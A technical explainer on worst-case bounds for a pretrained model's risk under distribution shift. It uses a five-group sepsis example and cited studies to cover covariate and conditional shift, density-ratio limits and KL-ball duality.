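# Bounding a pretrained model's error on a different population from calibration data

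## The problem and the quantities in the bound

A machine learning model can do well on the people in its test data and badly on others. Developers measure a model's error on labelled examples (cases with known answers) from a particular population, such as one hospital's patients or one bank's borrowers. Often somebody then wants to use the model on a different population but has no labelled examples from it. One way to deal with this is a worst-case bound, which takes the error on the first population and adds the largest increase that any population within a stated range could cause. If the new population falls within that range, the model's expected error there cannot exceed the sum.

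*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) studies models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographic data. The data covered 278,947 patient encounters over four years in one hospital's emergency department, 2.1% of them with sepsis. A second hospital in the same network had a similar mix of patients and a similar rate of sepsis, but its clinicians ordered a laboratory test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. The conventionally trained model was less accurate at the second hospital.

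The researchers could find this out because they also had the second hospital's diagnoses. A hospital that is only considering a model may have no such diagnoses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for MRI scans in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A local hospital may acquire its images differently and have no expert annotations, so nobody can tell whether the model still works. Their tool estimates performance from the model's confidence on the unlabelled images, but it gives only a single best estimate, with no upper bound on the error.

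The change in a model's performance between hospitals varies widely. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care, and found that only 84 tested a model at a geographically separate hospital. Those tests usually measured the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not. The AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospital, but the change ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Subtracting a fixed amount from the AUROC measured at the original hospital would therefore greatly overestimate some models' performance at a new one and underestimate others'. Two public American datasets were used in 70 of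 the 84 studies, so this spread may not be typical of hospitals elsewhere.

### The terms, with a small example

Suppose a hospital's patients fall into five equally large groups, and a sepsis model misdiagnoses patients in each group at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of patients | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% | 1.2 points |
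| B | 20% | 25% | 5.0 points |
| C | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| D | 20% | 13% | 2.6 points |
| E | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| All | 100% | | 10% |

A second hospital wants the model. It treats the same five kinds of patient, in proportions that nobody has yet counted.

The *loss* is the penalty for a single prediction. Here it is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. Other tasks need other losses: Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, mention the squared error of a numerical prediction, and a loss of 1 whenever a prediction interval misses the true value. The *risk* is the expected loss on a stated population, so the model's risk at the first hospital is 10%. That hospital's patients are the *source population*, written P, and the second hospital's are the *target population*, written T. *Calibration data* are labelled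 examples from the source that played no part in training, such as 1,000 of the first hospital's patients whose records the developers set aside. (The word has a separate use for predicted probabilities that match observed frequencies, which is not the meaning here.)

An input x is what the model receives about a case. In the example, x is just the patient's group, while in a real hospital it would be the whole record. The *conditional risk* R(x) is the expected loss over the possible labels of a case with input x; for group B it is 25%. The *density ratio* w(x) is how many times more common x is in the target than in the source. If group B made up 40% of the second hospital's patients, w(B) would be 2.

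*Covariate shift* is a change in how common the inputs are, while the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same. The second hospital might see more patients from group B, but a group B patient would be equally likely to have sepsis at either hospital. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) gives the example of credit models, which learn from approved customers and then score rejected applicants. Under covariate shift, the function R is the same for both populations, because neither the model nor the distribution of labels given x has changed. The first hospital's 25% for group B therefore holds at the second hospital, and only the group shares are unknown.

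### The central inequality

Write E_P[R] for the average of R over the source, which is the source risk, and E_T[R] for the average over the target. The *excess risk* is the difference, E_T[R] − E_P[R]. Nobody can compute it without knowing T. What an analyst can do is name a collection U of distributions, the *uncertainty set*, and assume that T is one of them. The *worst-case excess risk* is then

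Δ = sup over Q in U of ( E_Q[R] − E_P[R] ),

where "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these differences exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever some Q in the set attains it. The central inequality, as Gui and colleagues state it, is

E_T[R] ≤ E_P[R] + Δ.

The derivation takes two lines:

E_T[R] = E_P[R] + ( E_T[R] − E_P[R] )

E_T[R] ≤ E_P[R] + Δ, because T is one of the distributions over which Δ takes the supremum.

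The first line is arithmetic and holds for any two populations. The second relies on the only contestable premise, which is that the target lies in the set. This premise includes covariate shift, because every Q in the set combines its own mix of inputs with the source's distribution of labels given inputs. A hospital where group B patients have sepsis more often than at the first hospital is therefore outside the set, whatever its patient mix.

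Analysts normally include the source itself among the candidates. In that case, Δ cannot be negative and the bound never predicts an improvement. If the model does better at a hospital than on the source, the bound still holds but is loose.

What does the inequality give when the analyst assumes nothing about the second hospital's group shares? Let a share s of its patients belong to group B and the rest to group E. The target risk in per cent is then

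25s + 2(1 − s) = 2 + 23s,

and as s runs from 0 to 1 this takes every value from 2 to 25. No other mix can go outside that range, since an average cannot fall below its smallest term or rise above its largest. So Δ is 15 percentage points and the bound is 10% + 15 points = 25%, which is simply the error rate of the worst group. A model with a risk of 10% at home might have a risk of 2% or of 25% at the second hospital, and no quantity of data from the first would settle which.

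Even this very cautious bound assumes that the five error rates carry over to the target population and that there is no sixth group. The bound is as low as 25% only because the example groups patients so coarsely. If the inputs were whole medical records, the model might nearly always misdiagnose some rare kind of patient, and a bound that allowed any patient mix would then be close to 100%. To get a useful bound, the analyst has to rule out some target populations.

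### Where the computed bound can go wrong

So far the example has treated the error rates as known. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the only risk we can measure in practice is the empirical risk, the average loss on a sample. A computed bound can therefore be too low even when the inequality behind it is correct.

Sampling error in the source risk is the easiest part to handle. If the true risk is 10% and the calibration data cover 1,000 patients, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so the measured rate would usually fall between roughly 8% and 12%. With 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and standard confidence intervals account for the remaining sampling error.

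Estimation error in the worst case is harder to handle, because Δ depends on how the risk varies from one input to another. Only about 200 of the 1,000 patients would belong to group B, so the standard error of that group's rate is about 3 points, and the bound in the example depends only on that rate. Estimation is even harder with real inputs, since hardly any two patients have the same record. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) point out in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that the data contain the loss on each case but not the conditional risk. Using the loss in place of the conditional risk can greatly overstate the worst-case risk. A tenth of the first hospital's patients have a loss of 1, so a hypothetical target consisting only of them would have a risk of 100%, although no mixture of the five groups can exceed 25%.

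The set itself may also be wrong. If the second hospital treats a sixth kind of patient that the first hospital does not have, no reweighting of the first hospital's data can represent those patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency departments and intensive care units. Some events in intensive care cannot occur in an emergency department, so emergency records alone cannot give a reliable estimate of a model's performance in intensive care. A larger calibration sample reduces the sampling and estimation errors but does not correct a wrong set. We also cannot tell from the calibration data that the set is wrong, because the assumption that it is right concerns a population without labels.

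### Why the model must come first

The sampling argument above works only if the developers finish the model before anyone looks at the calibration data. Gui and colleagues call such a model *pretrained*, meaning that the calibration data are independent of it. Its average loss on those data is then an unbiased estimate of the source risk. A model trained on the same patients could have memorised their diagnoses, in which case its loss on them would be zero however badly it did on new patients.

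Choosing between models causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each with a true risk of 10%, on the same 1,000 patients. If the measured errors varied independently, the lowest would average about 8.2%, so a developer who chose that model and reported its score would understate its risk by nearly two percentage points, even without any shift. Choosing between candidates is a natural use for the bound. Gui and colleagues compute it for a family of prediction intervals, from narrow to wide, to pick a suitable width. Anyone who does this needs either a bound that holds for all the candidates at once or a fresh sample to check the one chosen.

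### Two meanings of excess risk

The excess risk in the central inequality compares one model's risk across populations. In learning theory, the term instead compares models on the same population. Lee and Ma define it as a model's risk minus the risk of the best model in some class. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* subtracts the Bayes risk, the smallest risk that any predictor could achieve. Cong Ma has coauthored papers that use the term in each sense, so the term alone doesn't show which is meant.

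The excess risk over the source can differ widely from the excess risk used in learning theory. Suppose the sepsis model has a risk of 10% at the first hospital and 14% at the second, where the best possible model would have 12%. Its excess risk over the source is 4 percentage points, and its learning-theory excess risk is 2. If the second hospital's patients were simply harder to diagnose, the excess risk over the source could be large while the learning-theory excess risk was zero. The excess risk over the source is also negative when the model does better at the second hospital, whereas the learning-theory excess risk is never negative.

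### Evaluation, robust training and the origins of the idea

The idea of preparing for the worst member of a set comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, in which one plans for the worst value an unknown quantity could take, without using probabilities. The proposal received little attention until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others developed it. Because planning for the single worst value can be needlessly cautious, distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but lets them vary within a set. Kuhn and colleagues call this an ambiguity set, and it plays the same role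 as the uncertainty set above.

The full problem in distributionally robust optimization is to find the decision whose expected loss is smallest under the distribution that is worst for that decision. When the decision is the choice of a model's parameters, this is robust training. In evaluation, the model is already given, so only the inner problem remains, which is to find the distribution that is worst for that model. Kuhn and colleagues call this inner problem "nature's subproblem".

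In the five-group example, robust training might produce a new model with a 14% error rate in every group. Its risk would be 14% for any patient mix, so the ceiling would drop from 25% to 14%, but the first hospital's risk would rise from 10% to 14%. Evaluation leaves the existing model's risk at 10% for the first hospital and its ceiling at 25%. The second hospital learns the ceiling from the evaluation and decides what to do.

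Evaluating a model is a smaller task than training one, so more people can do it. Subbaswamy and colleagues have in mind an outside reviewer, such as a drug regulator, who must judge a finished model and has no say in its training. Evaluation also takes much less computation. Li and colleagues note that one existing method of training against the worst subpopulation must solve an optimisation problem with n² variables at every step, where n is the number of examples. For 10,000 patients, that is 100 million variables.

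Researchers in causal inference reached similar bounds by a different route, also while trying to evaluate a finding. In 1958, Ronald Fisher objected that smoking might not cause lung cancer, since some genetic factor might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) recounts that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by calculating that, to explain the link, the factor would have to be nine times more prevalent in smokers than in non-smokers, which was highly implausible. Later methods, from Paul Rosenbaum in 1987 and Zhiqiang Tan in 2006, assumed a limit on the influence of a hidden factor and computed the range of effects possible under that limit.

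Jin and colleagues show that, under their own model of hidden factors, such ranges are solutions of distributionally robust problems. The source population is the people who received a treatment, the target population is those who did not, and the missing label is the outcome an untreated person would have had under treatment. The one difference from the hospital example is that a hidden factor can make outcomes differ between two people with identical records, so R(x) itself may change from source to target. A change in the distribution of labels given the inputs is called *conditional shift*, and a bound that assumes covariate shift does not account for it.

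## Deciding what may differ between the two populations

Before an analyst can bound the second hospital's risk, they have to decide which features of its patients and practices may differ from the first hospital's. How far those features may differ is a separate question. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises as

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x),

so a target can differ in how common the inputs are, in how the labels depend on them, or in both. Analysts can also split the distribution more finely, for example to separate who the patients are from what the doctors do.

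### Four choices of what may change

The most common choice is the covariate shift assumption, which Gui and colleagues make throughout. It allows P(x) to change but not P(y | x). The ceiling in the five-group example is the 25% found earlier if any patient mix is allowed. The assumption suits tasks where the input contains nearly everything that determines the label, such as naming the animal in a photograph. It is less safe for medical records, which leave out much that affects a patient's health.

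The analyst can instead let only a few attributes change, such as age, race or the length of a text. Li and colleagues call these core attributes and write them Z. The distribution of Z may change, but cases with the same Z keep their source distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose groups A and B in the example are older patients and groups C, D and E are younger ones. The average error rate is 15.5% for older patients and 6.3% for younger ones, so if only the age distribution may change, the bound is 15.5%. It is lower than 25% because the analyst has assumed that half of the older patients at any hospital belong to group B.

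The bound therefore depends on which attributes the analyst puts in Z. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied significantly when they considered age and race together rather than separately. Z can also include attributes that the model doesn't receive as input. A change in the distribution of such an attribute can alter the distribution of labels given the inputs, so the uncertainty set includes some conditional shifts.

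Sometimes the analyst expects one process to change while the rest stays the same. A second hospital might serve similar patients but order more laboratory tests. For such cases, Subbaswamy and colleagues sort all the variables, including the label, into three classes. Immutable variables keep their distribution. Mutable variables may change their distribution given the immutable ones. The remaining variables keep their distribution given the other two classes. The source distribution factorises as

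P(immutable) × P(mutable | immutable) × P(remaining | mutable, immutable),

and only the middle factor may change. If there are no immutable variables and every input is mutable, the scheme reduces to covariate shift.

In the example, suppose that the patients in groups B and D have had a laboratory test and those in A, C and E have not. The analyst makes age immutable and testing mutable. Older patients then make up 40% of the second hospital's patients, as at the first, but its doctors may test any share of each age group. In the worst case they test everyone, so that all the older patients have group B's error rate and all the younger ones have group D's. The risk is then

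0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 13% = 17.8%.

Reading this figure as the effect of testing everyone requires a further assumption. Doctors at the first hospital may test only the patients who look most ill, and the model may do badly on those patients whether or not they are tested. A hospital that tested everyone would then have many easier cases among its tested patients, and its risk could be well below 17.8%. For the causal reading to hold, the immutable variables must include whatever influences both the decision to test and the remaining variables. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the data include all common causes, it is enough to treat every variable that the test order does not affect as immutable. They also give a condition for data in which some common causes are missing.

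The label can be immutable. In their analysis of sepsis models, Subbaswamy and colleagues fix the joint distribution of demographics and disease status, and let the rate of testing given both vary. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that its doctors test 80 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. Of the tested patients, 47% have sepsis. If another hospital with the same patients tests 80 of those with sepsis and 360 of the others, only 18% of its tested patients have sepsis. A test order is much weaker evidence of sepsis at the second hospital, so the distribution of labels given the inputs differs even though the patients are the same, and a covariate-shift set would exclude that hospital.

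The most cautious choice is to let both inputs and labels change, which Li and colleagues treat as the case where Z contains both. The upper bound on the risk is then 100%. Limiting the size of the shift lowers the bound, but it stays high. Suppose the target must match some subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the first hospital's patients. If only inputs may change, the worst such subpopulation is group B, with a risk of 25%. If labels may change too, the worst one consists of all the misdiagnosed patients, who are a tenth of the total, and an equal number of others, so its risk is 50%.

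With no limit on the size of the shift, the bounds in the example are as follows.

| What may change | What stays as in the source | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Everything else, given age | 15.5% |
| Test ordering | Age, and diagnoses given age and testing | 17.8% |
| All inputs | Labels given inputs | 25% |
| Inputs and labels together | Nothing, apart from which cases can occur | 100% |

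A lower bound in this table covers fewer hospitals, so it is not a better one. The analyst should choose among the bounds based on what they know about the second hospital, such as whether its doctors follow the same rules for ordering tests.

### What unlabelled data can and cannot check

If the second hospital supplies 1,000 records without diagnoses, the analyst can count the patients in each group. If 400 are from group B, the patient mix has changed. But the analyst can't tell from the count whether sepsis is as common among group B patients there as at the first hospital.

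Suppose a quarter of the first hospital's group B patients have a weakened immune system, which nobody records. The model misdiagnoses 55% of them and 15% of the rest of the group, which gives the 25% in the original table. Now consider two target hospitals, each with exactly a fifth of its patients in each group. A quarter of group B have the immune condition at one, as at the first hospital, and three quarters have it at the other. The model's error rate in group B is 25% at one and 45% at the other, so its overall risk is 10% and 14%, respectively.

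The two hospitals' unlabelled records have the same distribution, so any calculation from those records alone, whether it uses density ratios or the model's average confidence, must give the same answer for both. Collecting more of these records will not help.

*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for clinical trials, where researchers want to know how well a treatment would work in a wider population. Its example is a trial of a blood pressure drug in which 15% of the participants carry a gene variant that affects how the body processes the drug, compared with 25% of the target population. If nobody records the variant, people with identical records can respond differently, on average, in the two populations. Outcomes can also differ because doctors in routine care give the treatment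 differently from doctors in the trial. Without outcomes from the target population, researchers cannot test for either difference.

Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift therefore depends partly on what the records contain. If both hospitals recorded immune status, their difference in immune status would be a covariate shift that the analyst could see in the unlabelled data. Adding variables to x can make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, even if the model does not use them.

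Adding variables also has a cost, because it makes the target more likely to contain combinations that never occur in the source. Under covariate shift, the analyst can write the target risk as a weighted average over the source,

E_T[R] = E_P[ w(x) R(x) ],

but only if every input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. This condition is called *support overlap*. For an input that the source lacks, w(x) would involve dividing by zero. This is why emergency records cannot stand in for intensive care.

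Unlike a conditional shift, a lack of overlap can show up in unlabelled inputs. If 5% of the second hospital's patients belonged to a sixth group, the analyst could count them and assume that the model misdiagnoses them all. Allowing any mix of the original five groups among the other 95%, the ceiling would be

0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 100% = 28.75%.

This is harder with whole medical records, because nearly every record is new in some respect and the analyst has to judge which differences matter.

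### How often real shifts are conditional

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on census, taxi and traffic accident data from one place or year and tested them on labelled data from another. To separate a change in the inputs from a change in the labels given the inputs, they compared the populations on a shared distribution of inputs, concentrated on those common in both. A difference in the model's performance on these shared inputs comes from the change in the labels given the inputs, and the rest of the drop in performance between the populations comes from the change in the inputs.

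| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi data | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
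| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income (artificial shift) | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by sampling different proportions of younger and older people, because the natural shifts in their data were mostly conditional. Across 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, conditional shift accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs, though the paper's introduction gives this share as 80%. The researchers suspect that missing variables are the main cause. For example, two people with the same census record may earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ. They expect strong conditional shifts to be rarer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

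These results are a serious warning against assuming covariate shift in tabular data, which includes many hospital records. But accuracy fell sharply in all 169 pairs, so the percentages do not measure how common conditional shift is among populations where a model continues to work well. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), an extended version of the study, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Conditional shifts were again the most common, and models trained with robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

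Results from social science experiments are more encouraging. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments, testing 25 hypotheses in all. They used each site's result to predict the result at another site, from which they used only the participants' characteristics. Prediction intervals that adjusted for differences in age, gender, education and similar characteristics still missed the actual result too often, so covariate shift did not explain all the differences between sites. However, on a standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. An analyst could therefore use the observed covariate shift to bound the unobserved conditional shift.

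The two sets of findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured how much each kind of shift reduced accuracy, while Jin and colleagues measured the size of the shifts. A large covariate shift can be harmless. If patients moved from group C to group E, the hospital's patient mix would change a great deal but the model's risk would hardly change. The laboratories were also trying to run identical experiments, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to similar settings. They would not expect the pattern to hold if, for instance, one study recruited university students and the next only middle-aged people. A hospital that chooses its own equipment and rules for testing is further from the settings they studied than a laboratory following a shared protocol.

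A few labels from the target population can help a lot when the shift is conditional. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, transferred models between US states, giving 7,650 source-target pairs across three census tasks. They then fine-tuned small neural networks on 32 labelled examples from the target state. When predicting public insurance coverage, this improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the worst 500.

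But fine-tuning produces a new model, so the old model's losses on the calibration data no longer apply. And 32 labels are too few to measure risk accurately. If the true error rate were 10%, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

### Repairing a conditional shift after deployment

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a conditional shift that cannot be ruled out in advance can be corrected for later. It uses models that sort users' requests by intent, each with a gate that passes a prediction only if it seems reliable enough. The researchers used labelled data to certify that at least 90% of the passed predictions are correct, then changed the data in controlled ways.

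In one experiment, researchers raised the share of requests that fitted none of the known intents to 30%. Accuracy on the requests that the gate accepted fell to 75.3%. Raising this share changes the mix of inputs, so reweighting can correct for it. With the exact weights, accuracy on accepted requests rose to 93.5%, but the gate accepted only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated from data, accuracy was 86.7% and the gate accepted 68.7% of requests.

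In another experiment, they left the inputs alone and turned a fraction of the confident, correct predictions into errors. Every density ratio was then 1, so reweighting changed nothing and only new labels could help. With a shift of 5%, recalibrating on new labels brought the share of correct predictions back to 91.3%, but the gate let through only about half of the requests. With a shift of 10%, the procedure could not certify any threshold, and the gate let nothing through.

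Monitoring was too slow to prevent harm. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are hard to detect with so few labels. A system that labels 5% of its cases has 100 labels after 2,000 cases, and an error rate of 10% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of 3 points, which is larger than the shift. Priye and colleagues designed these shifts to target the predictions that the gate rated most trustworthy, so other conditional shifts might do less damage. But a method that uses only inputs would miss even a mild one.

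### Allowing for a limited conditional shift

An analyst without target labels can instead allow for some conditional shift in the bound. Asiaee and colleagues do this with a cap, Λ, on how much the probability of any outcome can change for people with the same inputs. In the notation used here, the cap requires

1/Λ ≤ T(y | x) / P(y | x) ≤ Λ for every x and y.

When Λ is 1, labels have the same distribution in both populations given the same inputs, which is the covariate shift assumption. When Λ is 2, each outcome must be between half and twice as likely in the target population as in the calibration population, given the same inputs. For continuous outcomes, these limits apply to the probability density.

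Their work concerns the average effect of a treatment, but the cap also gives a simple bound on a model's risk. Write R_T(x) for the conditional risk in the target and ℓ(x, y) for the loss. Since losses are never negative,

R_T(x) = Σ ℓ(x, y) T(y | x) ≤ Λ Σ ℓ(x, y) P(y | x) = Λ R(x),

where the sums run over the possible labels. The conditional risk can therefore grow by a factor of Λ at most. Because this is true of every input, it is also true of every average over inputs, and the analyst can allow for both kinds of shift by multiplying the covariate-shift bound by Λ.

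With Λ = 1.5, the error rates in the five groups can rise by half, from 6%, 25%, 4%, 13% and 2% to 9%, 37.5%, 6%, 19.5% and 3%. If the patient mix stays the same, the overall risk can rise from 10% to 15% without any change in the inputs. If the mix can also change freely, the upper bound on the overall risk rises from 25% to 37.5%.

We can check that the labels can change this much by following the algorithm Asiaee and colleagues use to find the worst case. It first gives every outcome the smallest probability allowed, which is its source probability divided by Λ. It then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first, until each reaches its upper limit. In group B, 25% of patients have a wrong diagnosis and 75% a right one. Dividing by 1.5 gives 16.7% and 50%, which leaves 33.3% to assign. The algorithm adds 20.8 percentage points to wrong diagnoses, which brings them to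 their limit of 37.5%, and the other 12.5 points to right diagnoses, which brings them to 62.5%. The probabilities add up to 100%, so the worst case is possible.

For larger values of Λ, multiplying the error rate by Λ can overstate the worst case. With Λ = 4, this would give group B an error rate of 100%. But the share of correct diagnoses can't fall below a quarter of its original 75%, which is 18.75%, so the error rate can't exceed 81.25%.

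The cap has to hold for every group, so a hospital can violate the cap even if its overall risk is below the bound. At the hospital where three quarters of group B had the immune condition, the error rate in that group was 45%, or 1.8 times the original, which puts the hospital outside the set for Λ = 1.5. Its overall risk of 14% is still below the bound of 15%, but only because error rates in the other four groups did not rise.

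Asiaee and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials in which an unrecorded characteristic changed the treatment's effect. A standard confidence interval that assumed no conditional shift contained the true effect in only about 70% of simulations. Larger trials made this worse, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. With Λ = 1.4, the bounds contained the true effect in 97.6% of simulations. With Λ = 2, they always did but were about twice as wide.

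In a real trial, nobody knows the true effect, so nobody can choose Λ this way. Asiaee and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest Λ that would overturn the conclusion. For them, this is the point at which the range of possible effects first includes zero. A hospital could instead report the smallest Λ at which the risk could reach the highest level it would accept. If that level were 14% and the patient mix were unchanged, this Λ would be 1.4. To judge whether a shift of that size is plausible, Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing outcomes between groups that the records distinguish, such as younger and older patients who received the same treatment. They consider this only a rough guide, because estimates of density ratios are noisy in small samples.

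## Choosing the set of possible targets and computing the worst case

An analyst who allows only the patient mix to differ between the two hospitals must still decide how much it may differ. With no limit, the bound in the five-group example is 25%. The limit can be set in several ways, each with its own uncertainty set and bound.

Most of them restrict the density ratio w(x), which weights the source's patients. The weights cannot be negative, and they must average 1 over the source so that the target's shares sum to 100%. To compute the worst case, the analyst finds the weights the set allows that maximize E_P[w(x)R(x)]. The example has only five weights, one for each group, so we can check the answers by hand.

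### Limits on the density ratio

The simplest restriction is a floor a, below 1, and a ceiling b, above 1:

a ≤ w(x) ≤ b for every x.

With a = 0.5 and b = 2, every kind of patient must be at least half and at most twice as common at the second hospital as at the first. Gui and colleagues note that setting a = 1/Γ and b = Γ gives a standard model from sensitivity analysis, which grew out of the dispute about smoking.

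To find the worst case, first give every patient the weight a. This leaves 1 − a of the average weight to hand out, and it does the most damage on the riskiest patients. Raising a share s of the patients from a to b uses up s(b − a), so there is enough for a share

s = (1 − a) / (b − a).

The riskiest share s of the source therefore gets the weight b and everyone else gets a. The worst-case risk is

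a × E_P[R] + (1 − a) × (average of R over the riskiest share s).

In the example, s is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Group B fills 20 percentage points of that third and group D fills the other 13.3. Two thirds of group D then have a weight of 2 and one third have a weight of 0.5, which averages 1.5 for the group. The worst patient mix is 40% from group B, 30% from D and 10% from each of the others, and its risk is

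0.4 × 25% + 0.3 × 13% + 0.1 × (6% + 4% + 2%) = 15.1%.

The formula gives the same figure. The riskiest third has an average risk of 20.2%, and half of 10% plus half of 20.2% is 15.1%.

These limits suit an analyst who can defend a statement about every kind of patient. They are easy to explain to a hospital but hard to meet when x is a whole medical record. One specialist clinic could make a rare condition ten times as common at the second hospital, which would put that hospital outside the set. A floor above zero also rules out any hospital that lacks a kind of patient found at the first, so if the first hospital treats children and the second does not, the floor has to be zero.

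### Why the worst weights rise with the risk

In this calculation, riskier patients never get smaller weights. Gui and colleagues prove that the same is true for a broad class of uncertainty sets. Membership of such a set depends only on the distribution of the weights, meaning how large a share of the source has each weight, and not on which patients have them. The set must also contain the source itself, and making the weights less spread out must never take a target out of the set. (Formally, one distribution of weights is less spread out than another if it gives a smaller or equal average for every convex function.)

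The proof starts from any target in the set and builds another that is at least as bad, with weights that rise with the risk. The first step is to average the weights of patients with equal risk. Suppose group A contained two equally common kinds of patient, both with a 6% error rate, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Giving both a weight of 1 leaves the overall risk unchanged, because the total weight is the same and both kinds have the same error rate. The new weights are less spread out, so the new target is still in the set.

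The next step is to rearrange the weights so that the largest go to the riskiest patients. This doesn't change how many patients have each weight, so the target stays in the set. It also cannot lower the risk. If group A had a weight of 1.5 and group B a weight of 0.5, swapping them would raise the risk by

0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5) × (25% − 6%) = 3.8 percentage points.

In the example, a series of such swaps puts any set of weights in order, and no swap lowers the risk. With groups of unequal size, the rearrangement can leave different weights on patients of equal risk, so the proof averages those weights again.

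It follows that the worst case depends on the source only through the distribution of R(x). A medical record may have thousands of entries, but the calculation needs just one number from it. If groups A and B exchanged error rates, the bound would not move. (The analyst does need R(x) itself, and the calibration data contain only noisy losses.)

The result fails for sets that restrict which people can have which weights. For example, if only the age distribution may change, groups A and B must have the same weight, even though the risk in B is four times as high. The result also fails under an isotonic constraint, which requires the weights to follow the order of a given score.

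### Kullback–Leibler balls

Instead of limiting every weight, the analyst can limit an average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a target Q from the source is

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w(x)],

the average logarithm of the density ratio over the target's patients. It is zero when the two populations are the same and positive otherwise. The KL ball of radius ρ contains every distribution whose divergence from the source is at most ρ.

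The worst case over this ball is a search over all the distributions in it, but a dual formula turns it into a search over a single positive number λ. Kuhn and colleagues derive it for general losses. Applied to the conditional risk, it is

worst-case risk = inf over λ > 0 of ( λρ + λ log E_P[exp(R/λ)] ),

where "inf", the infimum, is the counterpart of the supremum for a minimum. We can see why the right-hand side is an upper bound by taking any Q in the ball and any λ. Rewriting the average over P as a weighted average over Q gives

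log E_P[exp(R/λ)] ≥ log E_Q[exp(R/λ) / w] ≥ E_Q[R]/λ − KL(Q‖P).

The second inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_Q[R] ≤ λ KL(Q‖P) + λ log E_P[exp(R/λ)],

and KL(Q‖P) is at most ρ. Every λ therefore gives a valid bound, and the best λ gives the worst case exactly. An analyst whose search stops slightly early gets a bound that is a little too high, which is the safe direction.

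With ρ = 0.1 in the example, and λ in percentage points like R, a λ of 40 gives a bound of 14.9% and a λ of 25 gives 14.0%. The best value is about 20.4, which gives 13.9%. The weights that attain the worst case are

w(x) = exp(R(x)/λ) / E_P[exp(R/λ)],

known as an exponential tilt because they grow exponentially with the risk. The worst patient mix is 38% from group B, 21% from D, 15% from A, 14% from C and 12% from E. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the same dual and tilt to random draws from a statistical model, and notes that the method requires nothing model-specific beyond the loss at each draw.

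With a radius of 0.895, the best λ falls to about 6.1, group B makes up 80% of the worst mix, and the bound on the risk rises to about 22%. This radius comes from Gui and colleagues' work on predicting the quality of Portuguese wines, with white wines as the source and red wines as the target. It is the median of 1,000 divergence estimates on random subsamples. A radius that large removes only 3 of the 15 points of excess risk that the hospital would face with no limit.

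For small radii there is a useful shortcut:

worst-case risk ≈ E_P[R] + √(2ρ Var_P(R)),

where Var_P(R) is the variance of the conditional risk over the source. In the example the variance is 70 squared percentage points, so the shortcut gives 13.7% at a radius of 0.1, close to the exact 13.9%. It shows that a model's bound depends on how unevenly its errors fall. It also shows that halving the radius reduces the excess risk by only about 30%, because the excess grows with the square root of the radius. A result that Kuhn and colleagues report implies that the shortcut is exact when R is normally distributed.

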